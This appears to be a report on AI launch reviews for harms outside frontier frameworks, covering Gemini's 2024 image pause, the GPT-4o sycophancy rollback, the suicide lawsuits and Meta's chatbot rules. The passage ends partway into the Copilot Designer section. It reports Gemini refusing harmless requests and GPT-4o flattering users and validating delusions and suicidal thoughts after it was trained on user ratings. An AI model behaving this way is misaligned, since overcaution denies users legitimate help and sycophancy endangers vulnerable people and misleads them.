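The frontier frameworks of Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft do not list bias as a risk. But in February 2024, Google switched off part of its Gemini chatbot three weeks after releasing it because of how it handled race. The affair drew politicians and investors into a long-running argument among researchers about whether fairness is part of safety.

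### The pictures and the pause

Google added an image generator to Gemini at the start of that month, and users soon began posting historically inaccurate pictures. MobileSyrup (2024) reported that requests for German soldiers of the Nazi era or the American Founding Fathers could produce racially mixed groups. Requests for Vikings or the Pope sometimes produced women or people of colour. Requests for white people often failed altogether, according to an NPR report carried by Michigan Public (2024), and conservative commentators accused Google of bias against white people.

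The pictures went viral in the week of 19 February, and that Thursday Google stopped Gemini from generating any images of people, according to Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*. Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, explained the decision the next day in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). He wrote that the feature ran on an existing image model, Imagen 2, and that Google had tuned the feature to avoid the known faults of image generators, such as violent or sexual pictures and depictions of real people. Google also wanted it to suit users all over the world, so that someone who asked for football players would see more than one ethnicity.

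The tuning didn't account for requests where a mix of people is plainly wrong, which explains the racially diverse Vikings. Over time, the model also became far more cautious than Google had intended and refused harmless requests, which explains the missing images of white people.

Raghavan's account is plausible but leaves a lot out. "Tuning" could mean extra training or instructions that Google silently added to users' requests. He did not say who tested the feature, or whether any of them had seen such pictures. It also matters when the model became too cautious, because testers could have noticed the change during development, but no review before launch would have caught all the refusals if it happened afterward.

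By the following week users had also found problems in Gemini's written answers, including one that equated Elon Musk's influence on society with Adolf Hitler's. On 27 February Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff in a memo that the responses had offended users and shown bias. *Google CEO calls AI tool's controversial responses 'completely unacceptable'* (Albergotti, 2024) reproduces the memo in full. Pichai promised structural changes, new product guidelines, stronger testing and "improved launch processes". With that last promise he came close to admitting that the launch review had failed, but he did not describe the old process or say whether anyone would gain the power to stop a launch.

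Google resumed generating images of people six months later, with a newer model called Imagen 3. Axios' *Google updates Gemini's AI image creator and resumes generating people* (2024) dates the announcement to 28 August. Paying subscribers got the feature first, in English. Google said in *New in Gemini* that it had improved its evaluation sets and red-teaming and had written clear product principles. It still did not allow photorealistic pictures of identifiable people, depictions of minors, or very violent or sexual scenes. The announcement included no test results and no score the feature had needed to reach.

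### A stop without a rule

The harm was a mixture of offence, false history and unequal service, since users could get pictures of some races and not others. None of this would count as harm under a frontier safety framework. Users raised the problem effectively with screenshots that anyone with an account could try to reproduce. Google's executives could stop the feature because it ran on the company's own servers, and they could do so with relatively little disruption by removing pictures of people and leaving the rest of Gemini running.

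It is not clear who inside Google could have objected earlier. *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (Albergotti, 2024) notes that the company had recently moved 90% of an AI ethics group, the Responsible Innovation Team, into its Trust and Safety team. The move makes it harder to tell whose job it was to give a warning, but it is not evidence that anyone ignored one.

None of Google's published rules would have blocked the feature's launch. Google DeepMind first issued its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, three months after the pause. Google's AI Principles included a commitment to avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias, but that was roughly the purpose of the tuning, and the principles set no test that a product had to pass. Even Microsoft's category of sensitive uses, the broadest trigger any of the big companies had published, would probably not have covered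 images that showed Vikings with the wrong ethnicity. Google may have had stricter private rules, but if so, they did not stop the launch.

Albergotti, who covered the affair for the news site Semafor, thought the real problem was a fixable technical mistake rather than bias. He said Google made the mistake because the race to release AI products had forced it to hurry. He is probably right that nobody set out to produce a female Pope. But the trouble began when somebody at Google decided which pictures would count as biased and adjusted the product accordingly.

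### Five things a bias test could measure

People arguing about Gemini used "bias" for several different faults. A tester would have to test for each separately, and Gemini would not have done equally badly on all of them. Google published no scores, so the last column is an estimate based on the public reports.

| Meaning of "bias" | How a tester could look for it | How Gemini would probably have done |
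| --- | --- | --- |
| Stereotyped defaults | Ask for "a doctor" a hundred times and count who appears | Well, because Google had tuned for variety |
| Unequal refusals | Make the same request for several ethnic groups and compare the refusals | Badly |
| False history | Ask for people from a known time and place | Badly |
| Political slant | Ask for judgments of comparable figures on the left and right | Badly in some written answers |
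| Unequal decisions | Change only the name on a loan or job application | Unknown, and the image tests would not reveal it |

Most critics of image generators had been asking for the first test. Users of other companies' tools, including OpenAI's, had complained that pictures of professionals showed mostly white people and that Black people appeared in stereotypical roles. If Google had required Gemini to pass that test before launch and run no others, Gemini would likely have passed, and the tuning that caused the scandal would have improved its score. The second and third tests would have caught most of the problem, and a tester with a list of historical groups could run them in an afternoon.

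A company that wants to include bias in a launch review has to choose which faults to test for, and that choice is partly political. The risk from biological weapons is hard to measure, but hardly anyone disputes that it is bad for a model to produce a working recipe for one.

### One field or two

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has warned for more than a decade that AI could wipe out humanity, thinks the two subjects should not share a name. Two weeks after the Gemini pause, he told Albergotti that keeping AI from killing everyone and getting banks to make fair loans with it are different projects, and that "it is usually wiser to think about different problems differently". Anthony Aguirre, executive director of the Future of Life Institute, said people should name the specific concern they have, such as deepfakes. Others worried that the word "safety" would become partisan. A participant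 in a White House AI advisory committee meeting that week feared that conservatives would come to see it all as "woke AI" if people discussed bioweapons and content moderation under one heading.

Alondra Nelson, who had led the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, replied that the narrow definition of safety was the newer one. She said that academics and technology companies' trust and safety teams had always understood safe algorithms broadly, and that the British government had tried to narrow the idea in 2023. Nelson and the philosopher Seth Lazar had made the case for the broad definition in *AI safety on whose terms?*, published in *Science* in July 2023. They argued that unchecked technology tends to serve those who want power or profit, at the expense of human rights, social justice and democracy. On this view, AI is not safe unless those values are protected too.

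The history of the term "AI safety" does not settle whether its meaning should be narrow or broad. Organisations worried about runaway AI used it in the narrow sense from early on, but *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the 2016 paper that set much of the field's technical agenda, covered unintended and harmful behaviour in general, whether or not the harm was enormous.

In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) give the most careful defence of the broad view. Under their "Safety Conception", research belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from developing or using AI systems. They compare this with a "Catastrophic Conception", which limits the field to catastrophes caused by future systems. They judge each definition by whether it explains why the field's central projects belong together and whether using it would lead to less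 harm.

On the first standard, they point out that most technical safety research uses existing models and has no special link to catastrophe. Methods for making a model hard to trick, or for understanding its inner workings, apply to any kind of harm. A language model can write hate speech and explain how to build a bomb because its training text included both. On the second standard, they argue that a field does the most good if it ranks projects by how much harm they would prevent. Limiting the field to catastrophes rules out some good projects before anyone has compared them.

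Harding and Kirk-Giannini respond to the worry that work on catastrophes would then lose out by saying that it would lose only its automatic priority. It would still come first if it prevented more harm than other work, though they suspect that it often wouldn't. They conclude that AI companies should not have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams.

This argument assumes that people would rank projects by merit once the boundary is gone, which Yudkowsky and the others doubt. A company committee responsible for both pathogen risks and image bias may well spend its time on whatever is in the news that week. Google dealt with the Gemini images within days of the uproar, and nobody had to show that they were the most harmful thing Gemini did. Merging two teams is also a bigger step than merging two research fields, because one of the teams may have the power to stop a launch.

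The broad definition would not have helped a reviewer much with Gemini. Harding and Kirk-Giannini say that safety work mostly assumes that an outcome is harmful and can be measured, and that challenges to those assumptions often fall outside the field. Much of the dispute over Gemini was about what counts as a harmful picture.

Albergotti defended separating bias from safety with a comparison to the US workplace safety agency, which handles physical dangers but not discrimination. But another agency, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, handles discrimination at work and can take employers to court. The comparison therefore supports having two separate teams if both have real power. At most AI companies, only the catastrophic-risk team is backed by a published threshold.

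### What the paper counts can show

Several groups have tried to settle the argument by counting research papers. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers on AI safety, found through database searches and citations. The largest group dealt with noisy data and unusual inputs that make a model fail. Only a few directly discussed threats to human existence. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh concluded that the field is much broader than its public image, and that tying it to extinction drives away researchers who doubt those predictions and makes them resist safety measures.

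Their method favoured that result. They searched databases of published work for words such as "safe" and "robust". They left out the online forums and most of the unpublished papers where researchers on catastrophic risk do much of their writing, which they acknowledge as a limitation. The range of topics they found also comes mainly from engineering, so it is good evidence that AI safety includes ordinary reliability but weaker evidence that it includes racial discrimination.

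Other counts suggest that the two camps rarely work together. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, examined 6,442 conference papers and found that 83% of collaborations stayed within one camp. About 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between the two camps. The separation may be less strict than these figures imply, because just over half of the researchers with at least two papers had used keywords from both fields.

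They trace the split to a complaint on each side. Ethics researchers say that a focus on speculative catastrophes takes money and talent away from helping people whom AI is already harming. Engineers on the other side say that demands for "justice" or "inclusivity" are hard to turn into changes to a model. The engineers' complaint matters more in a launch review, which needs a checkable result. But their complaint applies to only some fairness problems, since a tester can count unequal refusals as easily as successful hacks.

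Open hostility between the two fields is rare. A second study, *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026), used a language model to score about 3,500 papers from both fields and checked a sample by hand. About 95% did not seriously engage with the other side. Only 1.5% of ethics papers rejected the other field's approach outright, though that was more than four times the share of safety papers that did. The two fields came closest on whose values an AI system should follow, which is close to what went wrong at Google.

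Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, makes the sharpest criticism of the narrow view. She and Serena Oduro classified 69,290 conference papers and found that safety research had grown from 0.5% of the total in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, overtaking ethics. Of 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race and none made it the main subject. This is partly because each paper could go into only one category, and the definition of ethics included discrimination while that of safety covered misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. A paper mainly about racism would nearly always have been classified as ethics.

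Her main argument, which does not depend on the count, is that racism against Black people has been catastrophic by any fair measure, and she asks who decides what a catastrophe is. She cites a health algorithm, already in use, that referred too few Black patients for care. A hospital that makes such a mistake thousands of times may cause many deaths without any single disaster. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework counts deaths from a single incident, so nobody applying it would add these deaths together. The narrow side can reply that regulators and courts already deal with medical discrimination, whereas no institution could repair an extinction. That is a good reason to take extinction very seriously, but it does not explain why a company should have no threshold for harm from discrimination.

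### Governments redraw the line

In November 2023 the US government took the broad view of AI safety. Kamala Harris, then vice president, said in London that governments must address "the full spectrum of AI risk", from threats to humanity as a whole to threats to individuals and communities (Chen, 2023, *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”*). The new US AI Safety Institute's remit ranged from nuclear weapons to privacy and job skills.

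The policy writer Dean Ball thought this was a damaging mistake. In Hyperdimensional's *On the US AI Safety Institute*, written in early 2025, he called the definition hopelessly broad and said it had made the subject polarising. He agreed with critics who blamed "AI safety policy" for Gemini's images of Black Founding Fathers. Google's explanation doesn't support this, since Raghavan mentioned users around the world but no government policy. Ball was more convincing about the institute itself. Its staff mostly worked on catastrophic risks and, as far as he could tell, had published nothing "woke", yet many people in Washington believed it existed to censor AI. He wanted the new Trump administration to keep it for testing dangerous capabilities.

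In February 2025 Britain and the United States declined to sign a declaration at a Paris summit that called for "inclusive" and "ethical" AI, according to Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* (2025). Britain acted first when its technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February. Kyle (2025) wrote to a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The government also said the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech" (Fortune, 2025).

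How much changed is uncertain. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said its focus had been on security from the start, and Kyle insisted its work would not change. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported that the institute would "no longer" focus on bias, which implies it once did. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, was among those who objected.

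The British list does not follow the line that AI companies draw, since it includes fraud, which is rarely catastrophic. Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* pointed out that the harms on the list all have a clear perpetrator. An attacker, a fraudster or an abuser uses the model against somebody. When a model gives worse loan advice to immigrants, there is no such perpetrator, so the harm falls outside the British definition however many people it affects.

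In June 2025 the US Commerce Department also dropped the word "safety", renaming its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The institute remains part of NIST, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*. Bias returned to federal policy with a different meaning on 23 July, when President Trump signed an executive order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. Its first example was an AI model that had changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings. The description fits Gemini, though the order did not name it.

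Under the order, federal agencies may buy only language models that meet two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". Developers must not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers, and the order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of the dogma it covers. Contracts must require the supplier to pay for removing a model if the government cancels over a breach that the supplier has failed to fix. As part of showing that they comply, suppliers can disclose the model's standing instructions, specifications or test results.

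The order attaches a consequence to one kind of bias, which is more than most companies' frontier frameworks do for any kind. But it applies only to sales to the federal government, so a company that fails the requirement can still release the model to everyone else. The order also leaves developers with an awkward choice, because correcting a model that draws every doctor as a white man could look like fairness to Silva and like ideology to a federal buyer. The order is not about unequal loan decisions, which do the most damage to the people affected.

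### What a bias result can block now

Companies test for bias before launch, as OpenAI did with GPT-4 and Anthropic does now. A bad score can lead staff to retrain a model or change its instructions, and it gives an executive who already has doubts a reason to wait. But in most companies it cannot stop the launch by itself. Silva notes that most frontier frameworks don't specify how much worse a model must perform for one racial group before the company has to add safeguards.

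She found two exceptions. Cohere, a Canadian developer that sells mainly to businesses, lists discriminatory results from ordinary use as a risk in its framework. NVIDIA, which makes most AI chips and also releases models, lists "unlawful discrimination at scale" and sends such cases to an independent AI ethics committee for mandatory review. So a frontier framework can cover bias and name a body to review it, though a mandatory review is weaker than a veto.

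By using the word "unlawful," NVIDIA avoids much of the argument over what bias means, because legislators and courts have already defined it. But people lose protection if the law is weakened. Under such a rule, Gemini's images of Vikings would have raised no objection. Its refusals to show white people might have reached the committee if someone had tested for them.

Google managed without such a rule because the pictures were easy to share. One screenshot of a Black Nazi soldier was enough to embarrass the company, and a senior executive could see the problem at a glance. But a person who gets bad advice about a loan sees only one answer, which may look reasonable. A pattern of bias appears when someone compares thousands of answers, which the company is best placed to do before launch.

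## Flattery and mental health: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. The new version flattered people so heavily that the company began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI had launched it because the people who tried it before its release liked it, whereas the errors in Gemini's images of Vikings were obvious to anyone.

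Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a post-mortem dated 2 May, OpenAI wrote that the update had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, which could affect users' mental health. The post gives an unusually full account of how OpenAI decides whether to launch a model. The programmer Simon Willison, who had found the company's first explanation thin, compared the post to a good post-mortem of a service outage.

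### The checks before launch

| Check | What it examined | Could it block a launch? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tests on fixed sets of questions | Maths, coding, chat, personality, general usefulness | OpenAI did not describe these as blocking |
| Hands-on sessions with in-house experts, or "vibe checks" | Whether the model felt helpful, respectful and true to the Model Spec | Not by themselves |
| Safety tests | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus answers about suicide and health | Yes |
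| Tests for hallucination and deception | False statements and misleading behaviour | Rarely; OpenAI used them more to track progress |
| Frontier risk tests, for the most advanced models | Cyberattacks, biological weapons | Yes, under the Preparedness Framework |
| Red teaming, for frontier models and risky new features | Known harms and undiscovered ones | As part of the safety review |
| A/B tests, which give a small group of users the new version and compare | Ratings, preferences, how much people use it | OpenAI did not describe these as blocking |

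The tests that could block a launch mostly checked for misuse by people with bad intentions, so they could miss a flattering reply to a lonely person, which contains nothing forbidden. OpenAI did test answers about suicide, but a model can handle a direct question well and still agree with a user's darkest ideas over weeks of conversation.

The launch review did not measure sycophancy, although OpenAI's Model Spec included an instruction to avoid it. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that Anthropic had built a test for sycophancy in 2022. The New York Times investigation drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

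OpenAI's staff had worried about emotional harm for years. In 2020 they argued over Replika, an app for creating AI friends that ran on OpenAI's technology. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher, asked the model about suicidal thoughts and eating disorders, and it sometimes gave disturbing guidance. She later said that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". In autumn 2024 OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) studied 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't prove that ChatGPT made them unhappy, since unhappy people may use it more, but it gave OpenAI a reason to be suspicious of an update that made people come back more often. The company had not yet built its research on emotional reliance into the launch review.

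### Why the model learned to flatter

To turn a raw model into a chatbot, OpenAI first trains it on examples of ideal answers. It then has the model write its own answers, scores them with several "reward signals", and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. These signals include whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe and popular with users. The model's final behaviour depends on how much each signal counts.

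The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI initially assessed that this and other changes had together weakened its primary signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

For example, a user might describe a poor business plan. The primary signal would score a frank answer above a flattering one, but users would prefer the flattering one.

| Answer | Primary score | User rating | Total if ratings count for 20% | Total if ratings count for 40% |
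| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frank | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Flattering | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.66 |

Training favours frankness when the ratings count for less than a third of the total, and flattery when they count for more. Two changes that each added 20 percentage points to the weight of the ratings would look harmless separately, but together they would turn the model from frank to flattering. OpenAI's engineers had tested many changes separately before combining them, and each had looked beneficial.

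The ratings were probably not the only cause. OpenAI thought ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made the flattery worse in some cases. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) reports that one of OpenAI's model designers also blamed the standing instructions the model launched with.

The A/B test was poorly suited to catching the fault because it measured nearly the same thing as the new reward signal. OpenAI had trained the model to win users' approval, so a test of that approval was likely to produce a good result even if the answers had not improved.

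### From the testers' unease to the rollback

OpenAI's engineers made many candidate versions of the update and narrowed them to a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that in A/B tests, users preferred the answers of a version known inside the company as HH and were more likely to return to it daily.

The Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then tried HH and thought it felt off because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and praised users extravagantly. Accounts differ on how clearly the team said so. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion was never included in the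 formal test results. But if the employees are right, the people who made the decision could have had a specific warning rather than a vague feeling.

OpenAI described the choice as whether to hold back an update with good scores "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It chose to release the update, starting the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finishing on Friday, when Altman announced that the update had improved the model's intelligence and personality.

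Complaints came in over the weekend. ChatGPT told a user who was mocking it that a "soggy cereal cafe" had potential. More worryingly, it praised another who said they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls. Emmett Shear, who was OpenAI's chief executive for about three days in November 2023, was among those who warned publicly about the problem, according to VentureBeat. By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw HH. It changed ChatGPT's standing instructions late that night, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

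OpenAI never named the person who approved the launch. In July, Georgetown Law's brief still raised the questions of who had authorised the release and what scores the update had needed. The testers could raise the problem but had no power to delay the release while someone investigated.

After withdrawing HH, OpenAI went back to GG, a version from late March that was also flawed. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that the company did not want to lose GG's gains in maths, science and coding by going back further. HH was public for about four days, whereas hundreds of millions of people used GG through the spring and into the summer. GG may therefore have done more harm than HH, although its flattery was less obvious and did not provoke the same public outcry.

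### The promise to block a launch without a number

In its post-mortem, OpenAI promised to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch. It said it would do so based on indirect measurements or testers' judgments, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". The company also planned a sycophancy test, an early trial for volunteers, and fuller notes on what each update changed.

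On 15 April, OpenAI had made measurability a condition for tracking a severe risk. Seventeen days later, it promised to hold back launches over behaviour it could not measure precisely. The two positions can be reconciled, since the first applies to catastrophes and the second to everyday conduct. But an OpenAI employee could now argue, at least in principle, that an unpleasant personality should stop a launch even if no test had measured it.

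OpenAI did not say who would make that decision, how many testers had to object, whether their objection would automatically stop a launch, or who could overrule them. With HH, the company had listened to its testers and decided they were wrong. A promise to give their views more weight might have changed the outcome, but whoever approved HH would still have made the decision.

### New tests after GPT-5

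OpenAI's next default model, GPT-5, came out in August 2025. According to OpenAI, it was less sycophantic and gave poor answers in mental health emergencies over 25% less often than GPT-4o. Outside researchers at Stanford and MIT also found it safer. But OpenAI had no standard launch tests for emotional reliance, delusions or mania when it released the 15 August version. In October, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compared that version with a 3 October update on newly written tests.

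| Share of answers that broke no policy | 15 August version | 3 October version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mental health | 27.3% | 92.6% |
| Emotional reliance | 50.7% | 97.6% |
| Expressions of intent to self-harm (an older test) | 87.4% | 93.3% |

OpenAI built the new tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the poor August scores do not reflect ordinary use, and the tests probably exaggerate the improvement. Clinicians who compared the October version with GPT-4o found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers, a real improvement but smaller than the one in the test scores.

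The October version got slightly worse on hallucination, one item from the May promise. Its hallucination rate on a set of short factual questions rose from 49% to 52%. OpenAI released it anyway, which was surely right given how much better it responded to people in crisis.

On 27 October, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) announced that baseline safety testing for future models would cover emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide. More than 170 clinicians had helped write and grade answers. OpenAI had also set up a council of outside experts on mental health and human-computer interaction, which it planned to consult about allowing erotic conversations for adults. The clinicians and the council gave the company better advice, but OpenAI did not announce that either group could stop a release, or set out a minimum score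 for the new tests.

Commercial pressure continued. Some users found GPT-5 cold and felt they had lost a friend. In October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% before the end of the year. A tester who objected to a warmer model that month would have been opposing the company's plan for meeting that goal.

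OpenAI has since worked on recognising risk that builds up over a conversation, and in August 2026 it introduced ChatGPT for Teens, which limits how human the chatbot may pretend to be. In *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, Torney and Radesky welcomed the idea of a separate version for minors but wanted evidence that its protections worked.

As of early December 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have named any model it held back because of flattery or the risk to users' mental health. It may have retrained failed versions without announcing it, as often happens when a review works. For GPT-6 Astra, the one test OpenAI described as blocking was about alignment rather than distressed users.

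### The lawsuits and the week of testing in May 2024

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. In August his parents brought the first wrongful death suit against OpenAI, according to their lawyers, Edelson PC (2026). They allege that GPT-4o made him psychologically dependent, validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. He died two weeks before OpenAI released HH, so that update cannot have contributed. After his parents sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations.

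Seven more suits followed in November, on behalf of six adults and a 17-year-old. Four of the seven people had died by suicide. According to Fortune (2025), the suits claim that OpenAI knowingly released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic and manipulative. Tech Justice Law, which represents some of the families, says the company rushed the model to market "while bypassing meaningful safety testing".

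The best public evidence about that testing predates the suits. In 2024 the Washington Post reported, in an article carried by the Sun Journal, that OpenAI had compressed its Preparedness tests of GPT-4o into one week to meet a May launch date. Managers had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began. One employee said, "We basically failed at the process." A representative of the Preparedness team agreed that the timing had been "squeezed" but said a week had been enough. The team had held rehearsals, booked evaluators in several cities, and agreed with Murati that the company would launch an earlier, already tested version if the results were alarming. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company "didn't cut corners" but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful.

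"Bypassing" is too strong a word for what the Post described, since OpenAI did run the tests and its staff expected the model to pass. The tests concerned catastrophes such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. Persuasion, the closest category at the time, did not cover a model's effect on someone in distress, so another month of the same tests would probably not have revealed how GPT-4o would treat a suicidal teenager.

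OpenAI also released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year after its launch, so the model people were talking to in spring 2025 differed from the one OpenAI tested in May 2024. The compressed week of testing is therefore weak evidence about what caused the deaths. It is better evidence of how the company treated a launch date, which matters to a jury deciding whether OpenAI was careless.

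In February 2026 the San Francisco Superior Court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). By 1 December there were 33, all before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The family's suit concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died in April 2026, six months after OpenAI announced its new baseline tests. His father alleges that ChatGPT romanticised death and did not end the conversation when his son expressed suicidal thoughts. If the allegation is accurate, the new tests did not prevent the kind of failure they were meant to catch, though a single case cannot show how often such failures happen.

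OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service rather than a product. The distinction matters because the families of people harmed by a defective product generally do not have to prove that its maker was careless. If OpenAI wins this point, the families can still sue for negligence, but they would have to show that the company acted unreasonably, and the quality of its launch review would become central to the case. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) predicts that they will seek OpenAI's internal safety evaluations and red-teaming records, which might show who knew what about GPT-4o.

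In a separate case, a federal judge refused in April 2026 to halt a suit over a man who killed his mother and himself, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). Florida sued OpenAI in June, and eight more states sued on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, explain that the eight states accuse the company of making unfounded safety claims, testing too little, and using sycophancy to build dependence. Their complaints share lawyers and long identical passages, so they make essentially the same argument. No court appears to have decided yet whether OpenAI tested GPT-4o adequately.

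### Meta's approved rules for chatbots

OpenAI had no launch rule about flattery, but Meta had detailed written rules for its chatbots. In August 2025 Reuters reported on an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages, *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*, which defined what behaviour staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the chatbots. It allowed a bot to engage a child in "romantic or sensual" conversation, give false medical information, and make some statements that demean people because of their race.

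Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the document. It set a minimum standard and acknowledged that the permitted answers were not necessarily ideal. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. After Reuters asked about it, the company removed the passages on romantic talk with children, which a spokesman called erroneous and inconsistent with its policies. Two weeks later, Meta said it would train its chatbots not to talk with teenagers about self-harm, suicide, eating disorders or romance.

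Before August 2025, a Meta engineer who complained that a bot was flirting with a 13-year-old would have been objecting to something the company's rules allowed. OpenAI's testers could at least cite the Model Spec to support their objections. Having more departments review a model's behaviour therefore does little good unless one of them is responsible for assessing how conversations affect users. Lawyers and policy staff at Meta may have read the rules mainly for legal and political risk, and engineers for whether a model could follow them. This is a guess, but it would explain how so many people approved a passage that Meta could not defend once it became public.

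### Is behaviour too vague to stop a launch?

Many product managers would say that a chatbot's personality is a matter of quality, because people want different things from it. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first explanation of the April update, OpenAI said that no single default could suit 500 million weekly users. Warmth that one person finds cloying may help another through a bad night. If any tester who dislikes the tone can stop a launch, the company will ship the blandest model available.

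Experts also disagree about what a good answer is. Clinicians who judged for OpenAI whether answers in sensitive conversations were desirable agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. If half the answers were good, two people guessing at random would agree about 50% of the time. If a launch rule required a precise score on such a test, whether a model passed would depend partly on which clinicians the company had hired.

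But some flattery is easy enough to measure. Willison quotes Anthropic's finding that its chatbot behaved sycophantically in 38% of conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* describes two experiments in which people who used a sycophantic AI became surer that they were right, less willing to apologise, and more likely to say they would use it again. The researchers proposed testing models for sycophancy before release. Their result also casts doubt on usage as a measure of quality, because people were drawn back to an AI that had worsened their judgment.

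Zico Kolter of OpenAI's board has treated users' mental health as a safety matter. The case for treating a model's behaviour this way depends mostly on scale. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is 1.2 million people, though OpenAI warned that such rare events are hard to count. ChatGPT did not cause most of this distress, so the important consideration for a launch is how much a new version would change the outcome of those conversations.

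Suppose an update makes 1% of these conversations go badly when they would otherwise have gone well. An A/B test with 100,000 users would include about 150 people having such conversations in a week, and one or two would be worse off. Nobody would notice them among thousands of approving ratings. After a full release, the same update would harm 12,000 people a week. A small trial can therefore look excellent even when the launch does serious harm, and a company has to test such conversations deliberately because it won't see enough of them by chance.

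OpenAI reversed HH within days, which nobody can do with a published recipe for a pathogen. This is a good reason to demand less certainty before releasing a change to a model's personality than before releasing a dangerous capability, but only if somebody is watching for the harm. In spring 2025 OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and did not yet search conversations for signs of self-harm or distress. They would have had to learn about these from complaints, and a person who is happy talking to a model that agrees with their delusions has no reason to complain.

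OpenAI would also have lost little by delaying the April update, since it expected the changes to be so subtle that it did not plan to announce them. It could have let the Model Behavior team hold HH for a week while somebody wrote a rough test for sycophancy, much as the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) can ask for a deeper study of a model's biological abilities. The testers would have needed to show only that their worry was specific enough to check, not that HH was harmful.

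## Copyright, likeness and sexual imagery in image and video generators

People who complain about an image generator can usually point to the picture, whereas OpenAI's testers struggled to say what was wrong with the flattering version of GPT-4o. A company still has to decide which department should handle the complaint. A picture may infringe a copyright, misuse somebody's face or be a crime to possess. All three kinds of complaint came up at Microsoft, OpenAI and Elon Musk's company xAI between 2023 and 2026, in cases where nobody feared mass casualties.

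### Shane Jones and Copilot Designer

Copilot Designer was a Microsoft tool that used OpenAI's model DALL-E 3 to make pictures from written requests. Shane Jones, a software engineering lead at Microsoft, did not work on the tool, but he did red teaming and spent months testing both it and the model, according to WHDH's *A Microsoft employee warns that the company's AI tool can generate offensive*. He found that the tool sometimes added violent or sexualised content to harmless requests. He also objected that Microsoft marketed it as safe, including for children.

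Jones wanted Microsoft to withdraw the tool until it had better safeguards. Two press accounts describe the main steps he took: *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery* (O'Brien, 2024) and *Demons, Darth Vader mutilating babies, and sexualized women next to car crashes* (Windows Central).

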